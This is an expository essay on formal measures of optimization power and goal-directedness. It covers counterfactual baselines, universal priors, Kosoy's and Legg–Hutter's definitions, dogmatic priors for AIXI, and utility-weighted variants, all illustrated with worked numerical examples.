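The commenter compared this difficulty to one in thermodynamics. A glass of water has a *macrostate*, given by a few large-scale quantities such as its temperature and volume, and a *microstate*, given by the exact position and velocity of every molecule. Entropy grows with the logarithm of the number of microstates compatible with the macrostate. According to the physicist E. T. Jaynes, entropy measures the uncertainty of someone who knows only the macrostate.

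The commenter worried that this seems to imply that ice cubes melt because we become more uncertain about their state, which sounds wrong, since ice also melts when no one is observing it.

Suppose 100 gas molecules occupy the left half of a box, and someone removes the partition so that they spread through the whole box at the same temperature. The entropy rises by 100 bits, one per molecule, because an observer who knows only the volume and temperature no longer knows which half each molecule is in. An observer who could track every molecule would lose no information, but the gas would still expand. The molecules' motion causes the expansion, and the 100 bits measure how many more arrangements fit the first observer's description.

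Jaynes accepted that entropy depends on the choice of variables as well as on the physical system. Once two engineers agree to describe the gas by its volume and temperature, they calculate the same entropy, even if one of them knows where some of the molecules are. So a quantity can depend on a description that people choose without depending on what any of them knows. Altair's own answer was to replace probability with the length of the shortest program that describes a state. That program is shorter for an ice cube than for the same amount of liquid water.

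### The tidying robot

The main repair is to use a counterfactual baseline, which a commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* explained with a robot that tidies a room. The room can be either tidy or untidy, and the robot's builder gives it only a 1/2048 probability of being tidy without the robot. If the robot tidies the room, it scores log₂(2048) = 11 bits.

The 11 bits measure how unlikely a tidy room is without the robot, so they do not depend on how sure anyone is that the robot will work. Suppose a stranger gives the robot an even chance of working, while its builder is 99.9 percent sure it will. If each used their overall expectations as the baseline, the tidy room would score about 1 bit for the stranger and 0.001 bits for the builder. With the robot-free room as the baseline, it scores 11 bits for both.

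Knowing that the robot works does raise the *expected* score, which is the opposite of the effect Baker feared. An untidy room scores zero, so before the robot starts, the stranger, who is less sure that it works, expects an average of 5.5 bits, while the builder expects 10.99.

This holds only if learning about the robot doesn't change what we expect the room to be like without it. If the robot's expensive design is evidence that its owner is fussy and would otherwise have tidied the room herself, the baseline probability of a tidy room rises and the score falls.

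New facts about the robot-free room can move the score either way:

| What the observer learns about the room without the robot | Probability that it would be tidy | Bits for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Two small children are staying for the week | about 1 in a million (2^−20) | 20 |
| Nothing new | 1/2048 | 11 |
| The owner sometimes tidies before bed | 1/4 | 2 |
| A cleaner comes every other day | 1/2 | 1 |
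| A cleaner comes nine days out of ten | 9/10 | 0.15 |
| A cleaner always comes | 1 | 0 |

On average, learning more about the robot-free room raises the score of a robot that always succeeds. Suppose the baseline probability is 1/4, and the observer is about to find out whether a tidy housemate is home, with either answer equally likely. The probability will become 3/8 if the housemate is home and 1/8 if not, giving a score of 1.42 or 3 bits. The average score is then 2.21 bits, up from 2. The average probability stays at 1/4, but a decrease of 1/8 adds a whole bit to the score, while an increase of 1/8 removes only 0.58. Because the score is the negative logarithm of the probability, its average can't fall, whatever the observer expects to learn.

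### Certainty about the world without the robot

If the room would certainly have been tidy anyway, the robot scores zero, which seems right. If it would certainly have been untidy without the robot, the score is infinite. The commenter who proposed the example noted that we have to avoid probabilities of zero, as usual in Bayesian reasoning.

A comment under Altair's *Draft Introduction to Optimization* defends the infinite value on the grounds that such a result really would be infinitely surprising. Suppose the outcome is a number between 0 and 1, all equally likely without optimization, and lower numbers are better. Every result above 0 has a finite score, but exactly 0 scores infinitely many bits. This causes few problems in practice because measurements have limited precision. A result known only to be below 0.001 scores at least about 10 bits.

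The infinities are more troubling for an observer who knows everything. If the world is deterministic, that observer knows where the ball would have stopped without the arm. Suppose it would have stopped in the fifth-best slot. The tail probability is then 1 for that slot and every worse slot, and 0 for the four better ones. An arm therefore scores infinitely many bits whether it puts the ball in the fourth-best slot or the best one.

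With complete knowledge, an arm that improves on the fifth-best slot gets the highest possible score, so Baker's conclusion that nothing would count as an optimizer does not follow. But the only possible scores are then zero and infinity, which show whether the arm improved the result but not by how much.

### Replacing imagined worlds with an experiment

Another participant in the thread objected to the robot example, replying that the world goes only one way. An observer with all the information about the world would know that the robot tidies the room and could not have done otherwise, so there would be no relevant counterfactual. On this view, imagined alternatives exist only in minds, and a measure built on them would still describe an observer's model of the world rather than the world itself.

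The answer was that the formula compares the actual world with a fixed baseline, so learning more about the actual world can increase the distance between them as well as reduce it. If the objection is that an alternative stops making sense once we are confident about what happens, it counts against using counterfactuals to define anything. Anyone who dislikes imagined worlds can run a controlled experiment, recording what happens in a messy room with the robot and then in a room set up the same way without it.

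This procedure no longer relies on imagination, but a single comparison can't establish 11 bits, because estimating a small probability takes many runs without the robot. If 100 such runs produce no tidy room, we can be 95 percent confident that the probability is below about 3 percent, which gives the robot at least 5.1 bits. Showing at least 11 bits with the same confidence would take about 6,100 runs with no tidy room, and showing at least 20 bits would take about 3.1 million.

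The frequency also depends on what "in the same way" means. If we could reset every molecule of a deterministic room to its starting state, every run would end the same way and the frequency would be 0 or 1 again. Frequencies in between come from whatever the experimenter lets vary, such as who is at home and what is on the floor. More rooms will be tidy without the robot if they come from hotels than if they come from student housing.

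So an experiment replaces the observer's beliefs with a procedure for choosing and setting up rooms. Two people who follow the same procedure will get roughly the same frequency, regardless of how much they know about robots.

### Matching worlds with and without the system

In his 2012 post, Armstrong pointed out a problem that even a perfect experiment would not remove. The baseline covers worlds without the optimizer, but the outcome we want to score is a world that contains it. If outcomes are described completely, that outcome can't appear in the baseline. For example, a tidy room with a robot in the corner is not among the possible rooms without a robot.

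Armstrong's example is a system S that always brings about X₆, one of eight possible outcomes, X₀ to X₇. The claim that the eight outcomes are equally likely without S is about eight worlds that do not contain S. To say that S achieved "the same" X₆, we have to match one of these worlds to a world with S. It is hard to define the natural match, a world that is the same apart from S, because S may have large effects everywhere. Also, seven of the eight worlds with S are impossible, because S would never allow them, and it is hard to say what it means for a possible world to be the same as an impossible one.

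He concluded that the measure needs some kind of *coarse-graining*, grouping detailed states into broader classes and ignoring the differences within each class. "Tidy" and "untidy" are such classes, as are the slots of the tray.

One might hope that the preference ordering could do the matching by itself. The formula needs only the total probability of the robot-free worlds that rank at least as high as the actual one, so it is enough to rank both kinds of world together. But then the score depends on how the owner feels about having a robot in the room:

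| How the owner ranks the possible rooms | Robot-free rooms at least as good as a tidy room with a robot | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't care whether the robot is there | The tidy ones | 11 |
| Slightly prefers a tidy room without the robot | The tidy ones | 11 |
| Slightly prefers a tidy room with the robot | None | Infinite |
| Would rather have a mess than a robot | All of them | 0 |

In the third row, the owner's slight fondness for the robot raises the score from 11 bits to infinity, even though the robot does the same work. If we sort the rooms into only two classes, tidy and untidy, the score is 11 bits in every row, but it no longer reflects what the owner thinks of the robot.

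Broad classes can also hide damage. A robot that tidies the room but breaks a vase still scores 11 bits if the only classes are "tidy" and "untidy". Suppose the classes also record whether the vase is intact, the owner cares more about the vase than about tidiness, and the vase would almost certainly have survived without the robot. Then nearly every outcome without the robot is at least as good as the actual one, so the robot scores close to zero.

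People can usually agree on which differences to ignore for a household robot, but when a system affects everything, there may be no obvious way to separate the differences it brought about from those that come from its mere presence. Armstrong's problem doesn't make the counterfactual baseline incoherent, but it does mean that someone has to choose which differences the classes ignore.

### Finding the agent in order to forget it

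Demski (2023) raises a different objection in *Meaning and Agency*, based on an example from Yudkowsky. A visitor to an unfamiliar city gets a ride to the airport from a local friend. The visitor can't predict any of the friend's turns but can predict that they will arrive. To measure the friend's optimization power, we might use a driver who turns at random at each intersection as the baseline.

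Demski considers this baseline artificial because, to build it, the visitor has to forget that the friend is competent while keeping every other belief about the city, the car and the roads. The visitor does believe the friend is competent, so every route the visitor imagines ends at the airport on time.

It is often clear how to build such a baseline, but Demski doubts that it is clear in general. An algorithm for doing so would probably need an "agency detector", because one has to identify the agent before selectively forgetting it. He therefore regards the measure as a way to check agents that someone has already located, not a way to find them.

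The size of the circle also affects the score. Suppose the trip has ten intersections, each with three possible turns, and only one route arrives on time.

| What the visitor forgets | Chance of arriving on time | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 0.07 |
| The friend's knowledge of the city, leaving a driver who follows signs and gets each turn right four times in five | 10.7% | 3.2 |
| Everything that guides the friend's turns, leaving a random driver | 1 in 59,049 | 15.8 |
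| The friend altogether, so that the visitor takes a taxi | 90% | 0.15 |

Leaving more information about the friend out of the baseline doesn't always raise the optimization score. If the baseline leaves out the friend entirely, a taxi driver takes the friend's place, and the score loses most of its bits.

A commenter on *Meaning and Agency* defended the practice of mentally deleting an optimizer. Sometimes an observer notices an optimizer they had not been thinking about, as when someone climbs a hill expecting a natural forest, sees a grid of suburban houses, and realizes that this can't be random. At other times, the observer already knows about the optimizer and wants to judge its strength. For example, one can judge a friend's competence by imagining a typical person in the friend's place and comparing the outcomes. The commenter wrote that people do this all the time and that the results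 are meaningful.

Demski agreed that people can do it but doubted that there is a satisfying mathematical version, particularly one that does not already rely on a way of detecting agents. In the commenter's hill case, no deletion is necessary, because the climber's actual expectations did not include a developer. In the friend case, the circularity does no harm, because we already know who the optimizer is. It becomes a problem when the measure is meant to find an optimizer whose boundaries nobody knows. Altair had encountered the same difficulty with evolution and forest fires.

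### Demski's alternative

Demski's own definition uses the observer's honest beliefs, so it doesn't require any forgetting. It rests on a relation that he calls *endorsement*. Alice sees Bob as an agent with a certain goal if, when she learns what Bob chose, she would choose the same thing in pursuit of that goal. If C stands for Alice's way of choosing from a set of options A, the condition is

C(A | Bob chooses a) = a

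The visitor on the way to the airport meets this condition. If the visitor were driving and learned that the friend would turn left, the visitor would turn left too.

On this definition, Bob can still be an agent after Alice fully understands him. He meets the condition if Alice learns everything he knows and would still make the same choice. He may not meet it if she becomes better than him at what he is doing. One commenter noted that a strong chess player would not endorse a weaker player's moves, because she would not play them herself. Another objected that children are clearly agents, although adults do everything more competently. Demski answered that children often surprise him in pursuit of their own goals, and that one can also judge agency from the standpoint of an observer with less time, memory or data. Whether Bob counts as an agent therefore still depends on the observer, but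 more on the observer's ability than on whether Bob surprises them.

Endorsement also gives only a yes or a no, while optimization power gives a number. To compare agents, Demski suggests that Alice trusts Carol more than Bob if she would still follow Carol's choice after learning Bob's, but would not still follow Bob's after learning Carol's.

He had not checked whether such comparisons always produce a consistent ranking, and a commenter showed that they don't. Suppose the task is to guess a hidden coin toss. Y guesses right three times in four, Z guesses right 99 times in 100, and X reports only whether Z is wrong. Someone who hears X and Y should follow Y, and someone who hears Y and Z should follow Z. But someone who hears X and Z should not always follow Z, because X reveals Z's mistakes. Z therefore ranks above Y, and Y above X, but Z does not rank above X.

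### Absent, idle or random

Even if we know where the optimizer is, we have to decide what to replace it with. On the tilted tray, switching the arm off gave a different score from letting it drop the ball at random. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* also allowed for a predefined distribution over possible replacements.

Another proposed measuring from the status quo, meaning what would happen under a *null action*, such as doing nothing. Someone who turns $1,000 into $1,000,000 should get more credit than someone who already had $1,000,000 and did nothing. A null-action baseline gives this result because the second person ends up no better off than the baseline.

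An agent's absence, inaction and random behavior can lead to different outcomes. Suppose the owner of the tidying robot tidies the room herself one evening in four when she has no robot. When she has one, she leaves the work to it, even on evenings when it is switched off. A robot whose motors receive random commands knocks things over.

| What replaces the working robot | Chance that the room ends up tidy | Bits for the working robot |
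|---|---|---|
| No robot at all | 1/4 | 2 |
| The same robot, switched off | 1/2048 | 11 |
| The same robot with random commands | about 1 in a million (2^−20) | 20 |
| A cheaper model that usually works | 3/4 | 0.42 |

In all four rows, the robot does the same thing and the room ends up equally tidy. The 2 bits measure what the owner gained by getting a robot, and the 11 bits measure what she gained by switching it on tonight. Most of those 11 bits arise because she stopped tidying when she got the robot. The 20 bits compare the robot's program with no control at all, and the 0.42 bits would be useful to someone choosing between two models.

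None of these baselines is correct in general. With random action as the baseline, the parked car earns bits for not crashing. An idle baseline avoids this problem but needs an action that counts as doing nothing, which a swimmer or an airplane in flight may not have.

### Beliefs and comparisons

The disputes about the robot involve two kinds of dependence. Suppose two people agree to compare the working robot with the same robot switched off. One thinks the room would then be tidy once in 2,048 evenings and the other thinks once in 64, so they report 11 and 6 bits. These scores depend on their beliefs only in the way that any estimate does, because the two people disagree about a fact, and observing the room on enough evenings with the robot switched off will show which of them is closer.

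Now suppose that one person reports 2 bits because she is comparing the robot with having no robot, and the other reports 11 because he is comparing it with a robot that is switched off. They may agree about everything that would happen in either case. More evidence won't make their numbers match, and the numbers don't need to match, because the two people are answering different questions. Similarly, a car may be moving at 100 kilometers per hour relative to the road and 10 relative to a truck ahead, and learning how its engine works changes neither number.

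Baker's original objection concerns knowledge of the optimizer, and it fails once someone has fixed the comparison. The objection about map and territory remains stronger when nobody can run the comparison. For a household robot, we can measure how often rooms are tidy. But a single historical event, such as the first appearance of a species, has no population of reruns, and two well-informed people can agree on what to remove and still assign different probabilities to what would have followed. The number of bits then depends on each person's judgment about what would have happened, so a complete report has to include both the comparison and the person's reasons for the probability.

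## Can a prior over computer programs make the measure objective?

Counting outcomes equally gives different scores for different lists of outcomes, and nobody can run an experiment on an event that happens only once. Some researchers have therefore looked for a baseline they could derive from mathematics alone. Their main candidate weights each policy by the length of the computer programs that produce it.

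### The universal prior

If we write a computer program by tossing a coin for each bit, we get a particular program of ℓ bits with probability 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the probability. The *universal prior* gives each policy the total probability of all the programs that produce it. The computer running the programs must be *universal*, meaning that with a suitable interpreter it can run any other computer's programs. No valid program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. Some random programs never produce a policy, and we can leave their share of the probability unassigned.

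The *Kolmogorov complexity* of something, written K, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the example of a string of a trillion zeros, which has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A long irregular string usually has no program much shorter than itself.

A policy of complexity K has a probability of at least 2^−K. Since every policy is at least as good as itself, its optimization power can't exceed K. It can't exceed the complexity of any better policy either.

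This limits the score in the repeated number game. With a uniform baseline, an agent that always picks 8 passes 30 bits after about 45 rounds, and scores about 64 bits after 100 rounds and about 600 after 1,000. Suppose that, under the program prior, "always pick 9" has a 30-bit program. That program beats the agent however long the game lasts, so the tail probability is at least 2^−30 and the agent's score never passes 30 bits.

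The universal prior also helps with Toby Ord's complaint about easy tasks in large spaces. If a 50-bit program prints ten million zeros, printing them scores at most 50 bits instead of 9,999,999. A pleasant song probably needs a longer program, so it would score higher, as Ord thought it should.

### Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence

Vanessa Kosoy, who suggested this limit on the repeated-game score, uses the same idea in her definition of *goal-directed intelligence*. For a policy π, it is

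g(π) = −log₂ P(a random program's policy has at least as much expected utility as π)

The expected utility depends on a stated utility function and stated beliefs about the environment.

Kosoy has remarked that Yudkowsky's definition with a universal prior is essentially the computationally unbounded form of hers, once the utility function and beliefs are fixed. Policies take the place of outcomes and are ranked by expected utility.

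The word "essentially" is needed because her first version was slightly different. It used the length of the shortest program that does at least as well, rather than the total probability of all such programs. Suppose exactly 1,024 programs do well enough and each is 40 bits long. The shortest-program version gives 40 bits. The total probability is 1,024 × 2^−40 = 2^−30, so the total-probability version gives 30 bits.

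"Computationally unbounded" means only a program's length matters, not how long it runs. A fairly short program could play perfect chess by searching every possible continuation to the end of the game, and it counts even though it would never finish in practice. If that program is 5,000 bits long, no chess player can score more than 5,000 bits for playing to win.

Kosoy's bounded version also penalizes a program for the time and memory it needs, both in preparation and in use. The penalty for time is logarithmic, so searching through 2^n possibilities adds about as much as writing an n-bit answer into the program. For example, if each doubling of the running time adds one bit, a program that tries all 2^40 keys to a lock gets a 40-bit penalty for time, while a program that already contains the key gets a 40-bit penalty for length. Someone still has to choose how much weight to give each resource.

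### Charging for the goal

To infer what goal a system has, Kosoy also takes into account the complexity of the utility function U. In the version she developed for an AI alignment protocol, the probability of a goal is proportional to

2^(g(U) − K(U))

where g(U) is the system's score relative to that goal. Each bit of score doubles the goal's probability, and each bit in its description halves it. This is close to the message-length test for goals, with random programs as the baseline. The protocol is meant to let an AI learn and act on its user's values. Kosoy's overview *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) calls it "Physicalist Superimitation".

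Suppose a chess program's policy takes 50,000 bits to write down. The goal "win at chess" takes 1,000 bits to describe, and the program scores 1,300 bits relative to it, which leaves a surplus of 300 bits. The goal "make exactly the moves that this program makes" allows a score of up to 50,000 bits, but it also takes about 50,000 bits to describe, so its surplus is close to zero. The first goal is therefore about 2^300 times as probable as the second.

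A uniform baseline would give the opposite answer. If the system makes 60,000 yes-or-no choices, it scores 60,000 bits relative to the goal of making exactly those choices. Describing that goal still takes only 50,000 bits, so the system has a surplus of 10,000 bits, which grows with every further choice. With the universal prior, the score cannot exceed 50,000 bits, because the system's own program always reproduces its choices.

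Kosoy recommended the same subtraction for comparing an algorithm's scores across different goals. If the algorithm contains a description of its goal, its program gets longer as the goal gets more complicated. Its raw score may then vary even if it pursues every goal equally well.

Orseau and colleagues found that a general planning program limits the evidence for agency. The same limit applies to the unbounded measure when a computer can plan with the stated beliefs. The planner, the goal and the beliefs together make a program that does about as well as possible, so the surplus can't be much greater than the combined length of the planner and the beliefs. Kosoy's first version also subtracts the complexity of the beliefs, which reduces this limit to a constant.

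Kosoy at first thought that this made the unbounded version meaningless, then noticed an exception. If the beliefs are themselves a universal prior over environments, no program can compute them exactly, so no program can match the best policy. A policy that no program can match has an infinite score, and she calls such a policy *perfectly goal-directed*.

### Changing the machine

The length of a program depends on the language, so each universal prior belongs to a particular machine. Suppose that an interpreter of c bits lets machine B run machine A's programs. Any A-program of ℓ bits then becomes a B-program of ℓ + c bits, which is 2^c times less likely to come up. For any set S of policies,

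P_B(S) ≥ 2^−c · P_A(S)

Let S contain every policy at least as good as the one we are measuring. Taking negative logarithms gives

OP_B ≤ OP_A + c

If A needs an interpreter of d bits to run B's programs, then OP_A ≤ OP_B + d by the same argument. For any policy and goal, the two scores therefore differ by at most the length of the longer interpreter.

The argument requires S to be the same set on both machines, so the utility function and the beliefs must stay fixed. Changing only the machine can't reverse a ranking. If one policy is better than another, fewer policies do at least as well as it does, and its score is at least as high on every machine. But expected utility already gives that ranking. The bits were supposed to measure how far apart the policies are, and that measured gap can change with the machine.

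An interpreter may easily be longer than the score. If both interpreters take 10,000 bits, a score of 30 bits on one machine could be anything from 0 to 10,030 on the other. A score of a billion bits would hardly change, but a policy can only score that much if every program that does as well is at least a billion bits long.

We can also build machines that give almost any answer in the number game:

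- On the first machine, the program "1" produces "always pick 10", and a 0 followed by any ordinary program runs that program. "Always pick 10" has a probability of at least 1/2, so no agent scores more than 1 bit.
- On the second, every program that starts with fewer than 1,000 zeros produces "always pick 1", and 1,000 zeros followed by any ordinary program runs that program. An agent that always picks 2 now scores at least 1,000 bits.

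Both machines are universal, and on both of them the constant is larger than anything we would want to measure in this game.

Kosoy points out that if a policy is perfectly goal-directed on one machine, it is perfectly goal-directed on every machine, because its goal-directedness is infinite and adding or subtracting a constant leaves it infinite. But no program can produce such a policy, so this result never applies to an AI system that runs on an ordinary computer.

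### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter put the universal prior on environments instead of policies. An agent's *universal intelligence* is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum covers every computable environment μ whose total reward can't exceed 1, and V(π, μ) is the total reward agent π can expect in μ. Each environment defines its own rewards, so nobody has to state a separate goal. Simpler environments get more weight. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it only plays chess, which has a small weight. A basic learner that records which actions have brought reward and usually repeats them scores higher.

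Optimization power measures how rare a policy's success is among policies. Universal intelligence adds up a policy's success across environments, without comparing it with other policies or taking a logarithm, so changing the machine affects it differently. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Suppose that machine A has a 3-bit program for a matching game and a 6-bit program for a maze, and machine B has the reverse. An agent that earns full reward in the matching game and nothing in the maze scores 1/8 on A and 1/64 on B. An agent that masters only the maze scores 1/64 on A and 1/8 on B, so a three-bit change in each environment's complexity is enough to reverse the ranking.

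Legg and Hutter argue that complexity is nearly independent of the machine, differing between machines by at most a constant that is small for reasonable ones. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, shows that this isn't enough unless the machine is restricted. For any environment and any n, he constructs a universal machine on which the program "1" runs that environment. Programs that start with one to n zeros and then a 1 never halt, and a program that starts with n + 1 zeros runs the ordinary program that follows them. The chosen environment then gets weight 1/2, and all the others together get less than 2^−n.

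Choosing chess and setting n to 10 reverses Legg and Hutter's verdict on Deep Blue. If Deep Blue's expected reward at chess is 0.9 of the maximum, it scores at least 0.45. A basic learner that never gets any reward at chess scores less than 0.001, however well it does elsewhere.

Equal weights don't solve the problem. Hibbard considers finite environments that never return to the same state, and gives equal weight to all such environments with the same number of states. Every agent then has the same measured intelligence, which is the average of the possible rewards. This is a version of the no-free-lunch theorem.

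### Dogmatic priors

Hutter had earlier defined *AIXI*, a theoretical agent that starts from a universal prior over environments and always chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, but it has the highest possible universal intelligence when measured with the same reference machine that defines its prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that this result depends heavily on using the same machine for both.

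Their proof uses what they call a *dogmatic prior*. For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, there is an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. Until the agent deviates, it cannot tell this environment from a normal one. If the prior favors the punishing environment by 100 to 1, AIXI remains 99 percent sure of it and expects less than 1 percent of the maximum reward from deviating. It therefore follows the policy as long as it expects more reward than that from doing so.

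Several results about universal intelligence follow:

- An AIXI built for one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on another.
- Any computable policy, including doing nothing, comes arbitrarily close to the maximum score on some machine.
- For any AIXI, there is a machine on which it scores almost 0 while some other agent scores almost 1.

The last result has a short proof. AIXI takes some first action, and there is an environment that gives zero reward forever after that action and full reward forever after any other. If this environment gets 99 percent of the weight and the remaining 1 percent is divided among all environments in the old proportions, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. Every environment keeps at least a hundredth of its old weight, so none becomes more than 6.64 bits less probable.

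Leike and Hutter also construct a machine for agents with a fixed lifetime of m steps. Its programs begin with m random bits that scramble the agent's first m actions, so the rewards don't depend on what the agent does and every policy gets the same score. The construction fails if the agent's lifetime is longer than m steps.

They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of machine. If beliefs are fixed, changing the machine could alter the number of bits of optimization power but not the ranking of policies. It could change how universal intelligence ranks policies, and also how optimization power ranks them if the beliefs come from the same machine's universal prior. With dogmatic beliefs, doing nothing could be the best policy, and a capable agent that acted would score close to zero.

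### Can we restrict the machine?

Leike and Hutter consider their own machines unnatural. For example, every program on the machine that scrambles actions is longer than m bits. Defenders of the measures can therefore hope to rule such machines out. Hibbard reports that Legg and Hutter had discussed limiting the machine's complexity.

One way to do this is to require short interpreters between the chosen machine and some reference machine. Leike and Hutter reply that this only moves the choice to the reference machine. A strict limit also might not help much. The dogmatic machine needs an interpreter of only −log₂ ε bits, rounded up, to run ordinary programs, where ε is the level of expected reward below which AIXI stops following the favored policy. If ε is 0.01, that is 7 bits. The length of the interpreter that runs the dogmatic machine's programs on the ordinary machine depends mainly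 on the complexity of the ordinary machine and of the favored policy, so a limit would exclude a complicated policy more easily than "do nothing".

In 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a reference machine. He used the lengths of interpreters to work out how likely each universal machine is to simulate each of the others, then looked for a distribution over machines that would stay the same as machines simulated one another with those probabilities. He found that no such distribution exists.

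*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, mentions a "symmetric" prior that gives an agent acting at random a universal intelligence of 1/2. One way to get this is to pair every environment with a twin of equal weight in which each reward r becomes 1 − r. An agent that ignores what it sees earns r in one and 1 − r in the other, so it averages 1/2, and an agent that does nothing can no longer score near 1. But the ranking of agents that do respond to what they see still depends on the machine. Suppose one agent presses left after a high first reward and right after a low one, and another does the opposite. The first agent earns more on average in some pairs and the second in others, and the weights of those pairs depend on the machine.

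Hibbard prefers to describe environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, and to set both a minimum and a maximum program length. The minimum prevents a few very short programs from dominating the score. Numerical operations make similar actions likely to have similar results, as they often do in the physical world. Hibbard wants this bias because he thinks a useful measure has to be an abstraction of our world. That makes his proposal easier to defend as a practical test than as an objective baseline.

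Kosoy handles dogmatic beliefs by counting their description length against the score. In her first version, a policy has g bits of goal-directed intelligence only if every program that does as well is at least g bits longer than the goal and the beliefs combined. Beliefs under which any departure from a policy is punished have to contain a description of that policy, so their extra length roughly cancels what they add to the score. She contrasts this with universal intelligence and says that changing the machine changes her measure only by a constant. This is an advantage, but the constant can still be larger than the score.

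### Optimization as a fall in complexity

Alex Altair suggested a different use of Kolmogorov complexity in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. He had already used it to describe the difference between ice and water without referring to anyone's uncertainty. He proposed that optimization is objectively happening if the complexity of a system's state is falling, though he was still working through the mathematics. When a state has low complexity, an observer can predict more of it from fewer bits.

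For example, describing the order of a shuffled pack of 52 cards takes about 226 bits, while a short program can describe a sorted pack. Sorting the pack therefore lowers its complexity by perhaps 200 bits. Measuring the change this way doesn't require us to imagine the pack without the person who sorted it or to know what that person wanted. For a given machine, the complexity of a state doesn't depend on what an observer knows either.

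Program length is related to counting outcomes, because at most 2^n states can have programs of n bits or fewer. If a system has 2^N possible states, at most one in 2^k has a program of N − k bits or fewer. If simpler states rank higher, reaching one of these states scores at least k bits with a uniform baseline.

The constant remains, but it matters less for larger systems. A language with a very short command for one particular shuffled order of the pack of cards could make that order simpler than the sorted one, so that sorting the pack would raise its complexity. Freezing 18 grams of water reduces its entropy by about 22 joules per kelvin, or 2 × 10^24 bits, and the complexity of a typical state falls by about the same amount. The constant is negligible by comparison, because no practical programming language needs an interpreter anywhere near that long.

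Someone also has to choose the boundaries of the system. In a deterministic, reversible world that a computer could simulate, a program can calculate any later state from the starting state, the laws and the elapsed time, or run the calculation backward. The complexity of the whole world can therefore rise or fall only by about the length of a description of the laws and the time. A freezer makes the water simpler but makes the surroundings more complex by about the same amount, so the large number of bits applies to the water but not to the freezer and kitchen together.

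A more serious problem is that people often prefer complex states. Filling a blank notebook with a novel, shuffling a sorted pack of cards in a casino, and replacing an all-zero password with a random one all achieve their purpose while making the state more complex.

Suppose that 1,000 coins lie in a random arrangement, and a robot wants one exact arrangement and produces it. The approximate scores are:

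| Arrangement the robot wants | Uniform baseline (bits) | Universal prior (bits) | Fall in complexity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads, which has a 30-bit program | 1,000 | 30 | 970 |
| A pattern with a 100-bit program | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| A pattern with no program shorter than 1,000 bits | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The last two columns add up to the uniform score. With the universal prior, the robot scores most for a pattern that a random program would almost never print. Altair's proposal gives it the most bits for a pattern that is easy to describe, and none for the third pattern, even though the robot placed all 1,000 coins exactly as intended.

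We could instead measure how long a program has to be when it is given a description of the robot's goal. The complexity would then fall by about 1,000 bits in every row, but we would have to know the goal, which Altair's proposal does not require.

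## Can the measure reflect how much better an outcome is?

Every baseline so far has gone into the formula from *Measuring Optimization Power*, which uses only the ranking of outcomes. A score therefore stays the same even if the best outcome becomes a thousand times better than the second best.

Alex Altair described this loss in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*. Suppose two optimizers each reach an outcome that only a quarter of the baseline matches or beats, so both score 2 bits. The better outcomes are only slightly better for the first optimizer, but the second missed some that were enormously better. Altair found the first more impressive. If the second had instead avoided some enormously bad outcomes, it would be the more impressive one, though both would still score 2 bits.

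### A gamble that beats a better choice

The problem gets worse when actions have uncertain results, because an action with lower expected utility can have higher optimization power. *Optimisation Measures* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) gives an example with three outcomes that are equally likely in the baseline and have utilities 0, 3 and 4. The outcomes score 0, 0.58 and 1.58 bits. One action always produces the middle outcome, for an expected utility of 3 and 0.58 bits. Another produces the best or the worst outcome with equal probability, for an expected utility of 2 and an average of 0.79 bits.

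Leaving things alone, which is the baseline, has an expected utility of 2.33 and averages 0.72 bits. The gamble has a lower expected utility than even this baseline, but it averages more bits.

This happens because an average of bits is itself an expected utility, for someone whose utilities are 0, 0.58 and 1.58. That person gains more from moving from the middle outcome to the best than from the worst to the middle. With utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the move from the worst to the middle is the bigger gain. The baseline alone determines the implied utilities. If the worst outcome had a baseline probability of 3/4 and the other two 1/8 each, the outcomes would score 0, 2 and 3 bits. The certain middle outcome would then get 2 bits and the gamble 1.5, although nobody's preferences have changed.

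Stuart Armstrong had argued in 2012 that no averaging rule could work. He used eight equally likely outcomes, X₀ to X₇, with utilities from 0 to 7. An even gamble between X₄ and X₇ averages 2 bits, the same as getting X₆ for certain. If the utility of X₇ is raised to ten trillion, the gamble becomes far better than X₆, but both still score 2 bits. If the utility of X₆ is then raised to ten trillion minus one, X₆ becomes far better than the gamble, and both scores are still 2 bits.

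He then tried treating each gamble as an outcome, with a uniform baseline over all possible gambles. Getting X₇ for certain is then a single point in a continuous space, so its tail probability is zero and its score is infinite. If we keep the averaging rule, a gamble that gives X₇ with probability 10^−1000 and X₀ otherwise also gets an infinite score, even though nearly every other gamble is better. Armstrong concluded that the list of outcomes has to include, from the start, any gambles the system could bring about. He found this awkward because a Bayesian regards a gamble as uncertainty about which outcome will occur, not as an additional outcome.

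A commenter replied that we should drop the averaging and rank the gambles directly by expected utility. For utilities of 0, 3 and 4, a quarter of all gambles have an expected utility of at least 3, and two thirds have at least 2. The certain middle outcome therefore scores 2 bits and the even gamble scores 0.58, which ranks them correctly. The best outcome still scores infinity, but the commenter thought this harmless because nobody is absolutely certain. This proposal is close to Yudkowsky's other measure, which ranks plans. But a uniform baseline over gambles is no easier to justify than one over outcomes.

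### Counting utility from the worst outcome

The obvious way to bring utilities in is to weight each outcome by how good it is. But only ratios of utility differences are meaningful, so the weights need a starting point. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* takes the worst possible outcome, with utility u_min, as zero. It then replaces the tail probability with the share of the baseline's expected utility, counted from that zero, that comes from outcomes at least as good as x:

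OP(x) = −log₂ [ Σ p(y)·(u(y) − u_min), over y at least as good as x / Σ p(y)·(u(y) − u_min), over all y ]

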